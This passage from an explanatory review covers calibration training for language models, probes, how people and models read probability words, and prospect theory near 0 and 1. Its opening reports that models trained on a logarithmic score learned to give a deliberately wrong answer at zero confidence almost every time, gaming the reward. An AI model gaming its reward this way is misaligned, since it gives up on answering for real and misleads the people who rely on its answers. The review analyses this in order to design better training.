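Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score can bring this problem back even with the extra point. An honest answer with a 50 percent chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0 percent confidence would earn 0. The honest answer scores higher only if its chance of being right is above about 65 percent. Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game that allowed an invalid answer. The model trained on the logarithmic score gave the invalid answer almost every time, while the one trained on the Brier score guessed correctly 34 percent of the time. This didn't happen on HotpotQA, where the logarithmic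 version was only slightly less accurate and less well calibrated.

Developers can avoid this without giving up the logarithmic score's sensitivity near 0 and 1. The trick is impossible if the software fixes the answer before training the confidence, as Bani-Harouni and colleagues do. Damani and colleagues also prove that any proper score with a limited penalty is safe if the reward for a right answer is large enough. About 7 points would be enough with clipping at 0.1 and 99.9 percent, and about 14 with clipping at 1 in a million, but stated confidence would then make up a smaller part of the total reward.

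### Training hedges to match the model's own doubt

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) train a model to match its wording to how consistently it gives an answer, whether or not that answer is right. For each of 5,654 questions, they drew ten answers from the model and measured what share of the other nine were compatible with each one. They turned that share into a phrase such as "unlikely" or "very likely", had another model work the phrase into the answer, and trained the original model to imitate the results, without using a reward or an answer key.

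Eikema and colleagues measured faithfulness on a scale where 0.5 means that wording and consistency are unrelated and 1 that they match perfectly. For the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, faithfulness rose from 0.52 to 0.78, while accuracy fell from 23.6 to 21.9 percent. They acknowledge that a faithful model can still be confidently wrong, since it may give the same false answer every time.

The method handles the extremes badly. It labels any consistency above 90 percent "certain" and anything at 10 percent or below "impossible". With nine other answers to compare, "certain" means that none of them contradicted the answer. But nine agreements are compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to 28 percent, by the same calculation that gives the rule of three. The trained model called 34 percent of its own answers impossible, which is strange because it had just given those answers. Drawing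 more samples and reserving the strongest words for longer runs of agreement would make the labels more defensible, but it would take more computation.

### What these methods teach near certainty

All four papers summarise their results with averages or broad bands, and none gives separate error rates for answers above 99 percent or below 1 percent. Most of the methods couldn't produce those rates because their scales are too coarse. The next table shows how low the chance of error must be before each training score favours the highest rating.

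| Method | Highest rating | Chance of error below which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Llama | 100 out of 100 | 1 in 200 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen and Ministral | 9 out of 9 | 1 in 18 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | 10 out of 10 | about 1 in 45 |
| Damani and colleagues | 1, with decimals allowed | depends on the decimals used |

Bani-Harouni and colleagues argue that clipping at 99.9 percent has a negligible effect. This is true in their experiment because the next rating below 10 is 9, which means 90 percent. On a finer scale, the same clipping would leave a model no reason to distinguish 99.9 percent from 99.999 percent. Damani and colleagues' format allows such distinctions, but their Brier reward gives models little incentive to make them. A model that is right 99.9 percent of the time would gain an average of 0.000081 per question by saying so instead of saying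 99 percent.

Even with a better scale and score, grading errors would distort training as they distort tests. If grading software wrongly rejects 1 right answer in 100, a model that is always right would score best on average by stating 99 percent. Bani-Harouni and colleagues graded trivia answers by how many words they shared with the answer key, and Damani and colleagues required an exact match on HotpotQA. Both methods can reject a right answer because of its wording. For maths, Damani and colleagues kept only problems with numerical answers, which software can check almost perfectly. Such problems would be a good place to start training models on extreme probabilities, if the set included thousands of easy ones.

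### Better signals than the stated number

Developers can also estimate a model's confidence from its internal activity instead of relying on the number it gives. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict from this activity whether an answer is right. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a forecasting model. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 93 percent were right only 70 percent of the time. The probe had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated figures.

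This result is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it looks. The probe and the stated confidence were equally good at separating right forecasts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.76 each. The probe had just learned from past results which probabilities to assign, and a table for converting stated confidence, for example from 93 percent to 70 percent, might have worked as well.

The evidence from GLM-4.5-Air, a general-purpose model, is stronger. The probe also separated right forecasts from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.69, and it kept its advantage when Sarfati and colleagues excluded cases where the model had already written a probability in its reasoning. They also tested a model already trained for calibration on competition maths. A probe spotted its wrong answers better than other measures of confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.93 against 0.87 for the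 next best, which used token probabilities. But the model's stated confidence, after correction using past results, had a lower ECE than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143. A probe is therefore worth considering for flagging doubtful answers, but developers who mainly want accurate percentages may only need to correct the stated ones.

Correcting a model's stated probabilities doesn't require access to its internals. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, trained a separate one-billion-parameter model to adjust other models' forecasts, which generally made the forecasts more accurate and better calibrated. They trained it on event outcomes, using the logarithmic score, and on the spread of human forecasts. The human forecasts from the forecasting site Metaculus come as a histogram with 100 bars, so they don't distinguish 0.1 percent from 0.9 percent.

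Getting a model to state what a probe can detect is harder. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) preregistered an experiment that trained Gemma 3 4B on confidence figures based on how many of ten sampled answers were right. Before training, the model's stated confidence was barely informative, with an AUROC of 0.554, though a probe reached 0.805. Training lowered the AUROC of the stated confidence to 0.509 and reduced accuracy by almost 8 points. The plan had excluded every question on which the model's most common answer was wrong, so nearly all the remaining examples had a target of 95 percent, and the model learned to write high figures regardless of the question.

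Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, which was not in the original plan. AUROC rose to 0.774, above the 0.701 from the model's token probabilities, so the model had learned to state confidence in a way that helped separate right answers from wrong ones. But it wrote almost nothing except "5%" and "95%". Its 498 answers at 95 percent included about 114 errors, when a well-calibrated model would make about 25. The training targets never went above 95 percent, even for questions on which all ten sampled answers were right, so the model had no examples of when to claim 99 percent.

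## What people and models mean by words such as certain, impossible and unlikely

Assistants mostly express doubt in words, which can fail to convey even a well-trained estimate. Someone who reads that a mushroom is "unlikely to be poisonous" has to guess what probability the word means. Psychologists study such words either by asking people which number a word means or by showing them a range of outcomes and asking which one the word describes. The two methods can give very different answers, especially for "unlikely".

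### Which number a word means

In *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, Mosteller and Youtz (1990) combined 20 studies in which people put numbers on 52 expressions of probability. The participants were mainly students, doctors, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly between studies. The exception was "possible", which had distinctly different meanings for different people. "Always" averaged 98 percent, "certain" averaged 95 percent, and "impossible" and "never" averaged 1 percent.

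Taken literally, an average answer of 95 percent for "certain" would mean that things people call certain fail to happen one time in 20. The average probably exaggerates the doubt, because nobody can answer above 100 to offset the low answers. If nine people in ten say 100 and the tenth says 50, the average is 95. The same problem affects a YouGov survey in which Britons rated words from 0 to 10. "Almost certain" averaged 7.98 and "very unlikely" averaged 2.38. These averages show that some listeners hear the words as much weaker than a speaker might intend, but they are a poor guide to what a typical listener hears.

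Mosteller and Youtz also found a rough rule for modifiers. Adding "very" halves the distance to the nearer end of the scale, so if "likely" means 70 percent, "very likely" means 85 percent. Negating a word moves it to the other end and also halves its distance from that end, so "unlikely" means about 15 percent instead of the 30 percent that symmetry would suggest. Ordinary modifiers are therefore nearly useless for extreme probabilities. By this rule, it would take eleven "very"s in front of "unlikely" to get down to 1 in 10,000.

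An organisation can avoid some of this confusion by fixing the meanings in advance. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its authors a standard vocabulary. These are its main terms towards the two ends:

| Upper term | Probability | Lower term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
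| Extremely likely | 95–100% | Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Unlikely | 0–33% |

The IPCC's scale has only one term for the extreme probabilities at each end. "Exceptionally unlikely" would cover both a drug reaction that affects 1 patient in 150 and one that affects 1 in a million. One term is probably enough for climate projections, where the evidence rarely supports a finer distinction, but an assistant quoting a drug trial would need to add a number. A fixed vocabulary also helps only readers who know it. The IPCC uses "very unlikely" for probabilities up to 10 percent, while YouGov's respondents put the phrase at the equivalent of 24 percent on average.

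### Which outcome a word describes

The second method shows people a range of outcomes and asks them to choose one that fits a word such as "certain". *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) describes a typical task. People see a bar chart of how long a brand's laptop batteries lasted in a test, from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and complete a sentence such as "It is possible that the battery will last for … hours". For "certain", they most often choose the shortest time on the chart. For "possible", they choose the longest, which only 5 to 10 percent of the batteries reached. For "unlikely", they tend to choose a time longer than any battery lasted. Psychologists call this tendency to choose extreme values the extremity effect.

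The choice for "certain" makes sense if people mean "at least", since every battery lasted at least 1.5 hours. "Unlikely" is harder to defend, because people usually translate it as 10 to 40 percent, yet here they use it for something that happened 0 percent of the time. The researchers treat such an outcome as having no chance, which is slightly too strong. By the rule of three, if none of 100 tested batteries lasted four hours, up to 3 percent of all the batteries might still do so. But even 3 percent is far below the range people give for "unlikely".

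Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, found both readings in the same group of people. In one experiment, 242 people translated "unlikely" as 24 percent on average. But when they saw a chart of how many climate models predicted each amount of sea-level rise and had to name an "unlikely" amount, 60 percent chose one that no model predicted. Another group translated "there is a small possibility" as 19 percent, and only 11 percent of them chose such an amount. Misreading the chart doesn't explain the difference, because most participants answered all three questions about it correctly, and they chose amounts that no model predicted as often as those who made mistakes.

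The effect seems to depend on the particular word. When Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen let 114 people choose both the probability word and the battery life, only 15 percent of the usable sentences named an extreme value, and most named the middle one. But an AI assistant chooses the word for its user, and if it chooses "unlikely", the user may picture something that never happens.

*Understanding ‘Unlikely (20% Likelihood)’ or ‘20% Likelihood (Unlikely)’ Outcomes* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark, 2018) tested whether putting a number next to a word such as "unlikely" corrects how people interpret it. Its four experiments compared words alone, numbers alone, the word followed by the number, and the number followed by the word. People still favoured extreme outcomes, including values above the maximum, when they read "unlikely (20% likelihood)". A related paper, *‘Unlikely’ Outcomes Might Never Occur,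 But What About ‘Unlikely (20% Chance)’ Outcomes?*, also found the effect in this format, but people's estimates were more accurate with it than with the number alone, so the results do not justify dropping the word. An assistant that uses both should probably put the number first, because Jenkins and colleagues report the effect only for the two formats that begin with the word.

Using numbers also helps forecasters keep their credibility when an "unlikely" event happens. In *When unlikely outcomes occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2019) found that forecasters lost the least credibility when they had given a number, and it made no difference whether this was a single figure or a range.

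### Claims of certainty

*Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?* (Teigen and Juanchich, 2024) reports nine studies, with 2,784 people, that compared statements including the word "certain" with plain statements of the same fact. Adding the word often made a statement weaker, even though the standard scales put "certain" at the top.

In one study's scenario, two men in a pub estimate driving distances. Alfred says that a town is 50 miles away, and Bruno says, "I am certain" that another town is 50 miles away. Asked who seemed more confident, 58 percent of participants chose Alfred. In another study, each person saw only one version of a statement and rated whether it needed checking. People mostly accepted "Jack owns two cars", but thought "Jack surely owns two cars" might need checking. Across seven such pairs, 65 percent of the ratings for plain statements leaned towards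 not checking, compared with 43 percent for the versions that claimed certainty.

A likely reason is that people who have looked something up seldom mention how certain they are. Teigen and Juanchich described to participants short conversations in which one person asks a question and the other answers in one of three ways. The table shows how many participants thought the second person had checked the answer instead of guessing.

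| Question | Plain answer | "It is certain" or similar | "I am certain" or similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The time at night | 70% | 38% | 28% |
| The water temperature | 33% | 11% | 7% |
| The alcohol in a drink | 54% | 58% | 21% |

"I am certain" did worst in all three conversations, and it did worse than "it is certain" in predictions by experts. When a political scientist said "it is certain" that a candidate would win, 70 percent of participants thought he was more likely to be right than a colleague who made a plain prediction, compared with 42 percent when he said "I am certain". Teigen and Juanchich suggest that "I am certain" hints that somebody else disagrees, while "it is certain" implies a consensus.

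Plain statements didn't always do better. "It is certain" beat the plain version for two statements about the future, one on the election and one on sea-level rise. These were side-by-side comparisons, though, and participants may have concluded that the expert who didn't mention certainty wasn't certain. In the last study, where each person saw only one version, "it is certain" and the plain forecast did about equally well.

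The word "certain" can also change the quantity that people think a speaker means. One study described a plan under which 200 of 600 people in danger "will be saved". Among those who preferred this plan to a gamble, 61 percent expected exactly 200 survivors and 9 percent expected anything from 200 to 600. When the description said "it is certain that" 200 would be saved, 40 percent expected exactly 200 and 39 percent expected 200 to 600, so many more readers took the figure as a minimum. If an assistant says it is certain that a drug harms 1 patient in 10,000, some readers might likewise think that the rate is at least that high.

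The speakers in these studies were all people, and readers may judge a machine's "I am certain" differently. If the results also apply to AI systems, an assistant that has checked a fact should state it plainly, preferably with the source. A plain statement would be risky if the assistant had not checked, because many readers would assume that it had.

However, participants judged a wrong estimate less harshly when the speaker had admitted doubt. When they learned that both men in the pub had been 10 miles out, they rated Alfred's plain estimate 2.3 on a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely right). They rated Bruno's estimate 5.3 if he had said he was not certain.

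### "Unlikely" or "a small chance"

Two phrases can convey about the same probability and still draw attention to opposite outcomes. Psychologists test this by asking people to finish a sentence. In the sea-level researchers' first experiment, 91 percent of people completed "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because…" with a reason against a flood, such as the area being far from the river. When the phrase was "there is a small possibility", only 21 percent did. The two groups gave similar estimates of the probability, 19 and 15 percent.

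The IPCC's terms for low probabilities are all negative. Juanchich and colleagues suspected that these terms made scientists sound divided, because in conversation people often say "unlikely" to contradict someone. They ran eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, each participant read a single IPCC projection, estimated how many of 100 scientists would agree with it, and said whether it drew attention to the warming happening or not happening.

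| Projection | Scientists expected to agree, of 100 | Drew attention to the event happening |
|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely global warming will reach 3 °C | 42 | 34% |
| There is a small probability global warming will reach 3 °C | 59 | 75% |
| There is a 10–33% probability global warming will reach 3 °C | 62 | 79% |
| It is likely that global warming will not reach 3 °C | 40 | 39% |

The researchers conclude that negative wording undermines the appearance of consensus, and they recommend phrases such as "a small probability". Their results fit that conclusion, but there is a simpler explanation for part of the gap. Many people expect a lot of warming, so "unlikely to reach 3 °C" may sound false to them, and they would expect fewer scientists to agree with a statement that seems false. The researchers' sixth experiment is consistent with this explanation. Wording clearly affected perceived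 consensus when the projected temperature was lower than people expected, but had no significant effect in the high-emission version. Wording also had no significant overall effect on perceived consensus about winter rainfall in Britain.

The effect on attention was much more consistent, and it matters more for warnings. Juanchich and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when they read that a landslide was "unlikely" than when they read that it had "a small probability". But attention doesn't always lead to worry. People were about equally concerned whichever of the four projections in the table they read.

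For the mushroom, "there is a small chance that this is a death cap" reminds the forager of the danger, while "this is unlikely to be a death cap" encourages the forager to dismiss it. The negative form is appropriate when the user should dismiss the possibility, for instance when asking about an unfounded rumour. These experiments mostly concern phrases that people take to mean a probability of around 15 to 25 percent. "Exceptionally unlikely" and "an extremely small chance" have the same grammar as the phrases above, but whether they differ as much is a guess.

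### What models mean by the words

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what probability each of 11 expressions conveys and compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's averages for people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people. The models' answers were almost identical for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" and varied most for "possible", as people's answers do. Their average for "possible" was about 51 percent, compared with 37 percent for people.

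Between the fixed points, the models assign most words somewhat higher probabilities than people do. Petridis and colleagues found that models overrated both positive and negative words. Their abstract describes a systematic upward bias for negative words, but in the body of the paper the extra bias for these words averages only 2.1 percentage points, which could be chance, and it largely disappeared when the models had to explain their answers.

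If a model takes "unlikely" to mean a higher probability than its readers do, its warnings will be too weak. For example, if it correctly estimates a 25 percent risk of side effects but calls them "unlikely", a patient who takes that to mean 15 percent will underestimate the risk. This reasoning assumes that a model uses the same scale to choose words as to interpret them. Petridis and colleagues tested that assumption by asking each model for a word to match a number and, separately, what number that word meant. On average, GPT-5.5's second number was within 4.5 points of the original and Claude Opus 4.5's was within 6.6. Four small models were off by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time.

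A study by Mayank Kejriwal's group at the University of Southern California, published in *npj Complexity*, also found the closest agreement at the ends of the probability scale. *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough* (Ballon, 2026), an article from the university, reports that models differed from people on 13 of 17 phrases but came close on "almost certain" and "almost no chance". People took "likely" to mean a probability of roughly two-thirds, while GPT-4 often put it near four-fifths. The preprint, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), compared answers from 123 people with only 15 answers per phrase from each model. With so few answers, finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the meanings match. The models tested are also several generations old.

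Close agreement at the ends of the scale is only limited reassurance, because Petridis and colleagues told the models that 0 meant an event would definitely not happen and 100 meant it definitely would. That nearly gave them the answers for "impossible" and "certain". The models' averages for the two words add up to almost exactly 100, so the models evidently treated the words as 0 and 100. Mosteller and Youtz's average for "certain" was 95. Both studies measured such gaps in percentage points, which makes the gap between 95 and the models' average look small, as expected calibration error would.

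The tests also provide little evidence about how models choose words within the last percentage point. To test consistency, Petridis and colleagues drew 30 whole numbers between 0 and 100, of which on average only about one would be 0, 1, 99 or 100. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 lists of measurements and asked it to describe the chance that the next one would fall in a given range, using phrases from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not". It did better than random guessing, but it tended to keep the same phrase as the probability increased. Models' stated confidence similarly clusters on a few round values.

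Asking models for explanations caused a few errors at the ends of the scale. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, sometimes rated "impossible" at 50 percent and at least once at 90 percent, apparently because it confused the direction of the scale. Another small model, gpt-oss-20b, once rated "almost certain" at 1 percent because it had estimated how likely anyone was to type the prompt.

### Why a shared number is not a shared meaning

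Even if each word had an agreed number, there could still be misunderstandings between a model and its reader. People who translate "unlikely" as about 20 percent also use it for things that never happen. "Unlikely" and "a small possibility" have nearly the same number, but the first emphasizes that something may not happen and the second that it may. Listeners also combine the word with what they already believe. In Teigen and Juanchich's last study, people read a climate scientist's statement that "it is certain" that rainfall in Africa would fall by 20 percent within a decade. On average, they gave this a 62 percent chance, far below the 95 percent that people assign to "certain" on its own.

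Models' beliefs about a claim also affect how they interpret words such as "unlikely". *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) tested whether models could work out how sure another speaker was, regardless of whether the models judged the claim to be true. Seven of ten models matched phrases to numbers in a human-like way. But their answers changed with whether the claim was true, and knowledge of the facts biased them substantially more than it biased people. This could distort an assistant's summary of someone else's opinion. If a doctor writes that a diagnosis is "unlikely" and the assistant judges it correct, the summary may understate the doctor's doubt.

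To test whether a phrase works, researchers therefore have to ask readers more than what probability they think it conveys. They could also ask what outcome readers expect, whether readers think the assistant has checked, and what they would do next.

### How users react to an AI's doubt

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, measured how people responded to an AI system's hedges. They gave 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from real Microsoft Copilot answers. Four of the eight replies were wrong. One of these groups saw no hedges, and the other two saw hedges on a randomly chosen half of the replies.

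| Group | Agreed with the system | Answered correctly | Willingness to use it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| Half with "I'm not sure, but…" or similar | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Half with "It's not clear, but…" or similar | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI system | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges made people agree with the system less and get more answers right. In a further analysis, the improvement came from people accepting fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted many. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which could be due to chance.

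The hedges helped even though they were random and gave no clue to which replies were wrong. The system was wrong half the time, so nearly anything that made people trust it less was an improvement, and people with no AI system at all did best. This doesn't show that an assistant should say "I'm not sure" more often. If an assistant were right 99 percent of the time, random hedges would mostly lead people to abandon correct answers. They would also make the hedges on the few doubtful replies easier to ignore.

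The experiment also doesn't settle which wording is stronger. Only the first-person group differed significantly from the group without hedges. But within the groups, agreement dropped more from plain to hedged replies when the hedge was impersonal (from 85 to 71 percent) than when it was in the first person (from 80 to 73 percent). The first-person wording did clearly reduce people's willingness to use the system, which may make developers reluctant to adopt it.

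Kim and colleagues didn't test claims of certainty, but their participants evidently noticed when the AI didn't hedge. One wrote that when the AI seemed confident, "I assumed he was correct most of the time". Teigen and Juanchich's results would predict this assumption, which was mistaken for the four wrong answers. According to Petridis and colleagues' summary, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that users systematically overestimate how accurate models' answers are. Longer explanations made users more confident whether or not the answers were more accurate. An assistant can therefore sound surer than it should just by answering plainly and at length, without using any word for certainty.

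## How people weigh stated probabilities near zero and one

A decision weight is how much a possible outcome influences a choice. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) gives the best-known account of how decision weights differ from probabilities. It predicts the largest differences near 0 and 1, where there is also the least evidence.

### Lottery tickets and insurance

Economists at the time mostly assumed that people follow expected utility theory, multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and choosing the option with the highest total. Kahneman and Tversky tested this by giving students and university staff hypothetical choices about money. The amounts were in Israeli pounds, and a typical family took home about 3,000 a month. Two problems, each answered by 72 people, involved a probability of 1 in 1,000.

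| Problem | Gamble | Sure alternative | Chose the gamble | Chose the sure thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.1% chance of winning 5,000 | Win 5 | 72% | 28% |
| 14′ | 0.1% chance of losing 5,000 | Lose 5 | 17% | 83% |

The gamble and the sure amount have the same expected value in both problems. Most people nevertheless preferred what amounts to a lottery ticket in the first and an insurance policy in the second. Kahneman and Tversky explain both choices by giving the 0.1 percent chance a decision weight above 0.1 percent. If v is the value of a sum of money and w the decision weight, then preferring the lottery ticket means that

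$$w(0.001)\,v(5000) > v(5) \quad\Rightarrow\quad w(0.001) > \frac{v(5)}{v(5000)}$$

Each extra pound usually matters a little less to people than the one before, so 5,000 pounds is worth less than 1,000 times as much to them as 5 pounds. The ratio on the right is therefore higher than 0.001, and the weight must be higher still. The same reasoning works for losses.

People were also insensitive to differences between tiny probabilities. When the choice was between a 90 percent chance of winning 3,000 and a 45 percent chance of winning 6,000, 86 percent of people chose the smaller, likelier prize. When the chances of winning the same prizes were 0.2 and 0.1 percent, 73 percent chose the larger prize. The smaller prize was twice as likely as the larger one in both cases, but this affected their choices much less when both chances were remote.

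### The certainty effect

People also give extra weight to outcomes that are certain, which Kahneman and Tversky call the certainty effect. They demonstrated it by adapting a problem from the economist Maurice Allais. One option offered a 33 percent chance of 2,500, a 66 percent chance of 2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The other was a sure 2,400, and 82 percent of participants chose it, although its expected value was slightly lower. Kahneman and Tversky then removed a 66 percent chance of 2,400 from both options. The choice was now between a 33 percent chance of 2,500 and a 34 percent chance of 2,400, and 83 percent preferred the first.

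Under expected utility theory, removing a component that two options share cannot reverse a person's preference between them. Yet 61 percent of participants reversed their preference by making the popular choice both times. A 1 percent chance of getting nothing put them off when the alternative was certain, but a difference of one percentage point hardly mattered when both options were risky.

The economist Richard Zeckhauser's thought experiment about Russian roulette illustrates the same point about danger. Suppose someone forced to play can pay to have one bullet removed from a six-chamber revolver. Most people feel they would pay far more to go from one bullet to none than from four to three, though each removal cuts the chance of death by one-sixth. Kahneman and Tversky note that economic reasoning favours paying more in the second case, because money is worth less to someone who will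 probably not live to spend it. They found a similar preference when they asked 95 Stanford students about an insurance policy that cost half the normal premium and covered damage only if the accident happened on an odd day of the month. Asked to imagine that they found full insurance barely worth its price, 80 percent of the students refused the half-price version, although expected utility theory implies that anyone who dislikes risk should accept it.

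An assistant that rounds a small risk down to zero may therefore mislead people more than the size of the rounding suggests. A reader who sees "no risk" instead of "a risk of 1 in 10,000" may respond to the apparent certainty as well as to the lower number.

These patterns have mostly held up. A team led by Ruggeri (2020) gave 17 of the problems from 1979 to 4,098 people in 19 countries. Across the whole sample, 94 percent of the results replicated, though most effects were smaller than in the original. The certainty effect appeared in every country, as did the shift towards the larger prize when both prizes were unlikely. The contrast between the lottery ticket and the insurance policy was statistically significant in only 63 percent of the countries, and was not significant among participants recruited for payment.

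### Overweighting and overestimation

Kahneman and Tversky distinguish overweighting a small probability from overestimating it. Their participants didn't have to estimate anything, because each problem stated the probability. They add that any reasonable person knows a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, but may still give heads a decision weight below 50 percent when making choices.

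A patient who believes a drug reaction affects 1 person in 100, when the true rate is 1 in 10,000, is overestimating the risk. An assistant can correct that by giving the right figure. A patient who accepts the figure of 1 in 10,000 but acts as though it were 1 in 500 is overweighting the risk, and repeating the figure may not help. A patient can do both, and outside the laboratory the two are hard to tell apart. Someone who refuses the drug might be doing either, or might dread the reaction so much that refusing is sensible even at 1 in 10,000.

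### What happens at the ends

"Prospect Theory: An Analysis of Decision under Risk" (1979) says that "highly unlikely events are either ignored or overweighted", and that people either neglect or exaggerate the difference between high probability and certainty. The probability weighting function, which relates stated probabilities to decision weights, is therefore "not well-behaved near the end-points". Prospect theory is often summarised as the claim that people overweight small probabilities, but this omits the cases where people ignore very small ones.

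Kahneman and Tversky suggest how people could come to ignore some small probabilities and give others too much weight. People simplify their options before weighing them, and may discard a very unlikely outcome or treat a very likely one as certain. If they keep the unlikely outcome, there may be a limit to how little weight they can give it. Someone who reads that a mushroom has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being poisonous might therefore treat it as safe or worry about it far too much, with little in between. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledge that their theory doesn't fully explain insurance, since people sometimes ignore small probabilities of disaster entirely. Whether people ignore a risk or give it too much weight depends partly on how they learn about it.

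An average can hide the fact that some readers ignore a small risk while others give it too much weight. Suppose half the readers of a "1 percent" warning ignore it and the other half give it a weight of 2 percent. The average weight is exactly 1 percent, which makes the readers look accurate even though none of them weighed the risk correctly.

### The 1992 formula

The original paper showed only a hypothetical curve. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, replaced it with a formula:

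$$w(p) = \frac{p^{g}}{\left(p^{g} + (1-p)^{g}\right)^{1/g}}$$

"Advances in Prospect Theory" (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) models the weight people give a stated probability as a curve whose shape depends on a parameter, g. If g is 1, the weight equals the probability. As g falls below 1, the curve becomes steeper near the ends and flatter in the middle. Tversky and Kahneman estimated g separately for each of 25 graduate students. The median was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

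For a 1 percent chance of a gain, p^0.61 is 0.0603 and (1 − p)^0.61 is 0.9939. Their sum is 1.0541, which becomes 1.0903 when raised to the power 1/0.61. Dividing 0.0603 by 1.0903 gives a weight of 0.055, or 5.5 percent. The same calculation gives a weight of about 91 percent for a 99 percent chance.

| Stated probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.36% | 0.17% |
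| 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.84% |
| 1% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| 99% | 91.2% | 94.5% |
| 99.9% | 97.7% | 98.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.4% | 99.8% |

Raising the chance of a gain from 99 percent to certainty adds almost 9 points of weight, while raising it from 50 to 51 percent adds about half a point. The formula also shrinks the ratios between small risks. The two mushroom replies, "99% sure" and "99.999% sure", imply risks that differ by a factor of 1,000. If the formula for losses held for risks that small, the weights of those risks would differ by a factor of only about 110.

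The formula may not hold for probabilities that small. Tversky and Kahneman call it a reasonably good approximation between 5 and 95 percent, which excludes even the 1 percent and 99 percent rows. They did test those two probabilities. A computer offered each student a series of choices between a gamble and various sure amounts, to find the sure amount the student considered as good (or as bad) as the gamble. Only eight of the 56 gambles used a probability of 1 or 99 percent, and none used a more extreme one.

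The next table compares the students' median answers for those eight gambles with the formula's predictions. The predictions also depend on the value assigned to each sum of money, which Tversky and Kahneman estimated by raising the sum to the power 0.88.

| Gamble | Expected value | Median answer | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of winning $200 | $2 | $10 | $7 |
| 1% chance of winning $400 | $4 | $12 | $15 |
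| 1% chance of losing $200 | $2 | $3 | $5 |
| 1% chance of losing $400 | $4 | $14 | $10 |
| 99% chance of winning $200 | $198 | $188 | $180 |
| 99% chance of winning $400 | $396 | $377 | $360 |
| 99% chance of losing $200 | $198 | $190 | $188 |
| 99% chance of losing $400 | $396 | $380 | $375 |

The students did overweight the 1 percent chances, but very unevenly. Doubling the possible loss from $200 to $400 more than quadrupled the median answer, while doubling the possible prize raised it by only a fifth. At 99 percent, the formula overstates how much the students discounted the gambles. Their answers fit the general idea of prospect theory better than this particular curve, and 25 students are too few to establish the curve's shape near zero and one.

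### How much the estimates vary

There is now much more evidence for ordinary probabilities. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering the choices of about 52,000 people in 69 countries. It compared how sensitive people were to probability in each study, using a measure that plays the same role as g in the 1992 formula. A value of 1 means that people's weights respond fully to changes in probability, and lower values mean that they respond too little. The mean was 0.68 (95 percent credible interval 0.66 to 0.70).

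That narrow interval describes the average across studies, but individual studies vary widely. Imai and colleagues put the probability that a new study would find a sensitivity below 1 at 99.2 percent, so the direction of the distortion is well established. Its size is less certain, and differences in subjects, rewards, location, method and other recorded features explained only 21.5 percent of the variation in sensitivity between studies.

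The method of measurement explained more of the variation than any other feature. Sensitivities were 0.17 lower, on average, in studies where people chose between a gamble and each of a list of sure amounts than in studies where they made single choices between two options. They were 0.11 lower in studies with hypothetical money than in those with real money. Other differences between the studies may account for part of these gaps. Tversky and Kahneman offered series of sure amounts and didn't pay students according to their choices, which may be one reason their figure of 0.61 for gains is below the average.

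A difference of 0.17 in sensitivity matters much more for extreme probabilities. In the log-odds formula described below, it changes the odds corresponding to the decision weight by a factor of about 1.5 when the stated probability is 10 percent, and almost 5 when it is 1 in 10,000. An average curve is therefore a poor guide to how a particular reader will treat "1 in 10,000".

### Three curves below 1 percent

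Researchers use several formulas for the weighting function. Besides the 1992 formula, the main ones are a curve by the economist Drazen Prelec and one that is a straight line in log-odds. In their simplest forms, they are

$$w(p) = e^{-(-\ln p)^{g}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{w(p)}{1-w(p)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{g}$$

Fuller versions of both add a second number that raises or lowers the whole curve. Imai and colleagues found that this number averaged 0.98. Leaving it out changes little here because that is close to the neutral value of 1.

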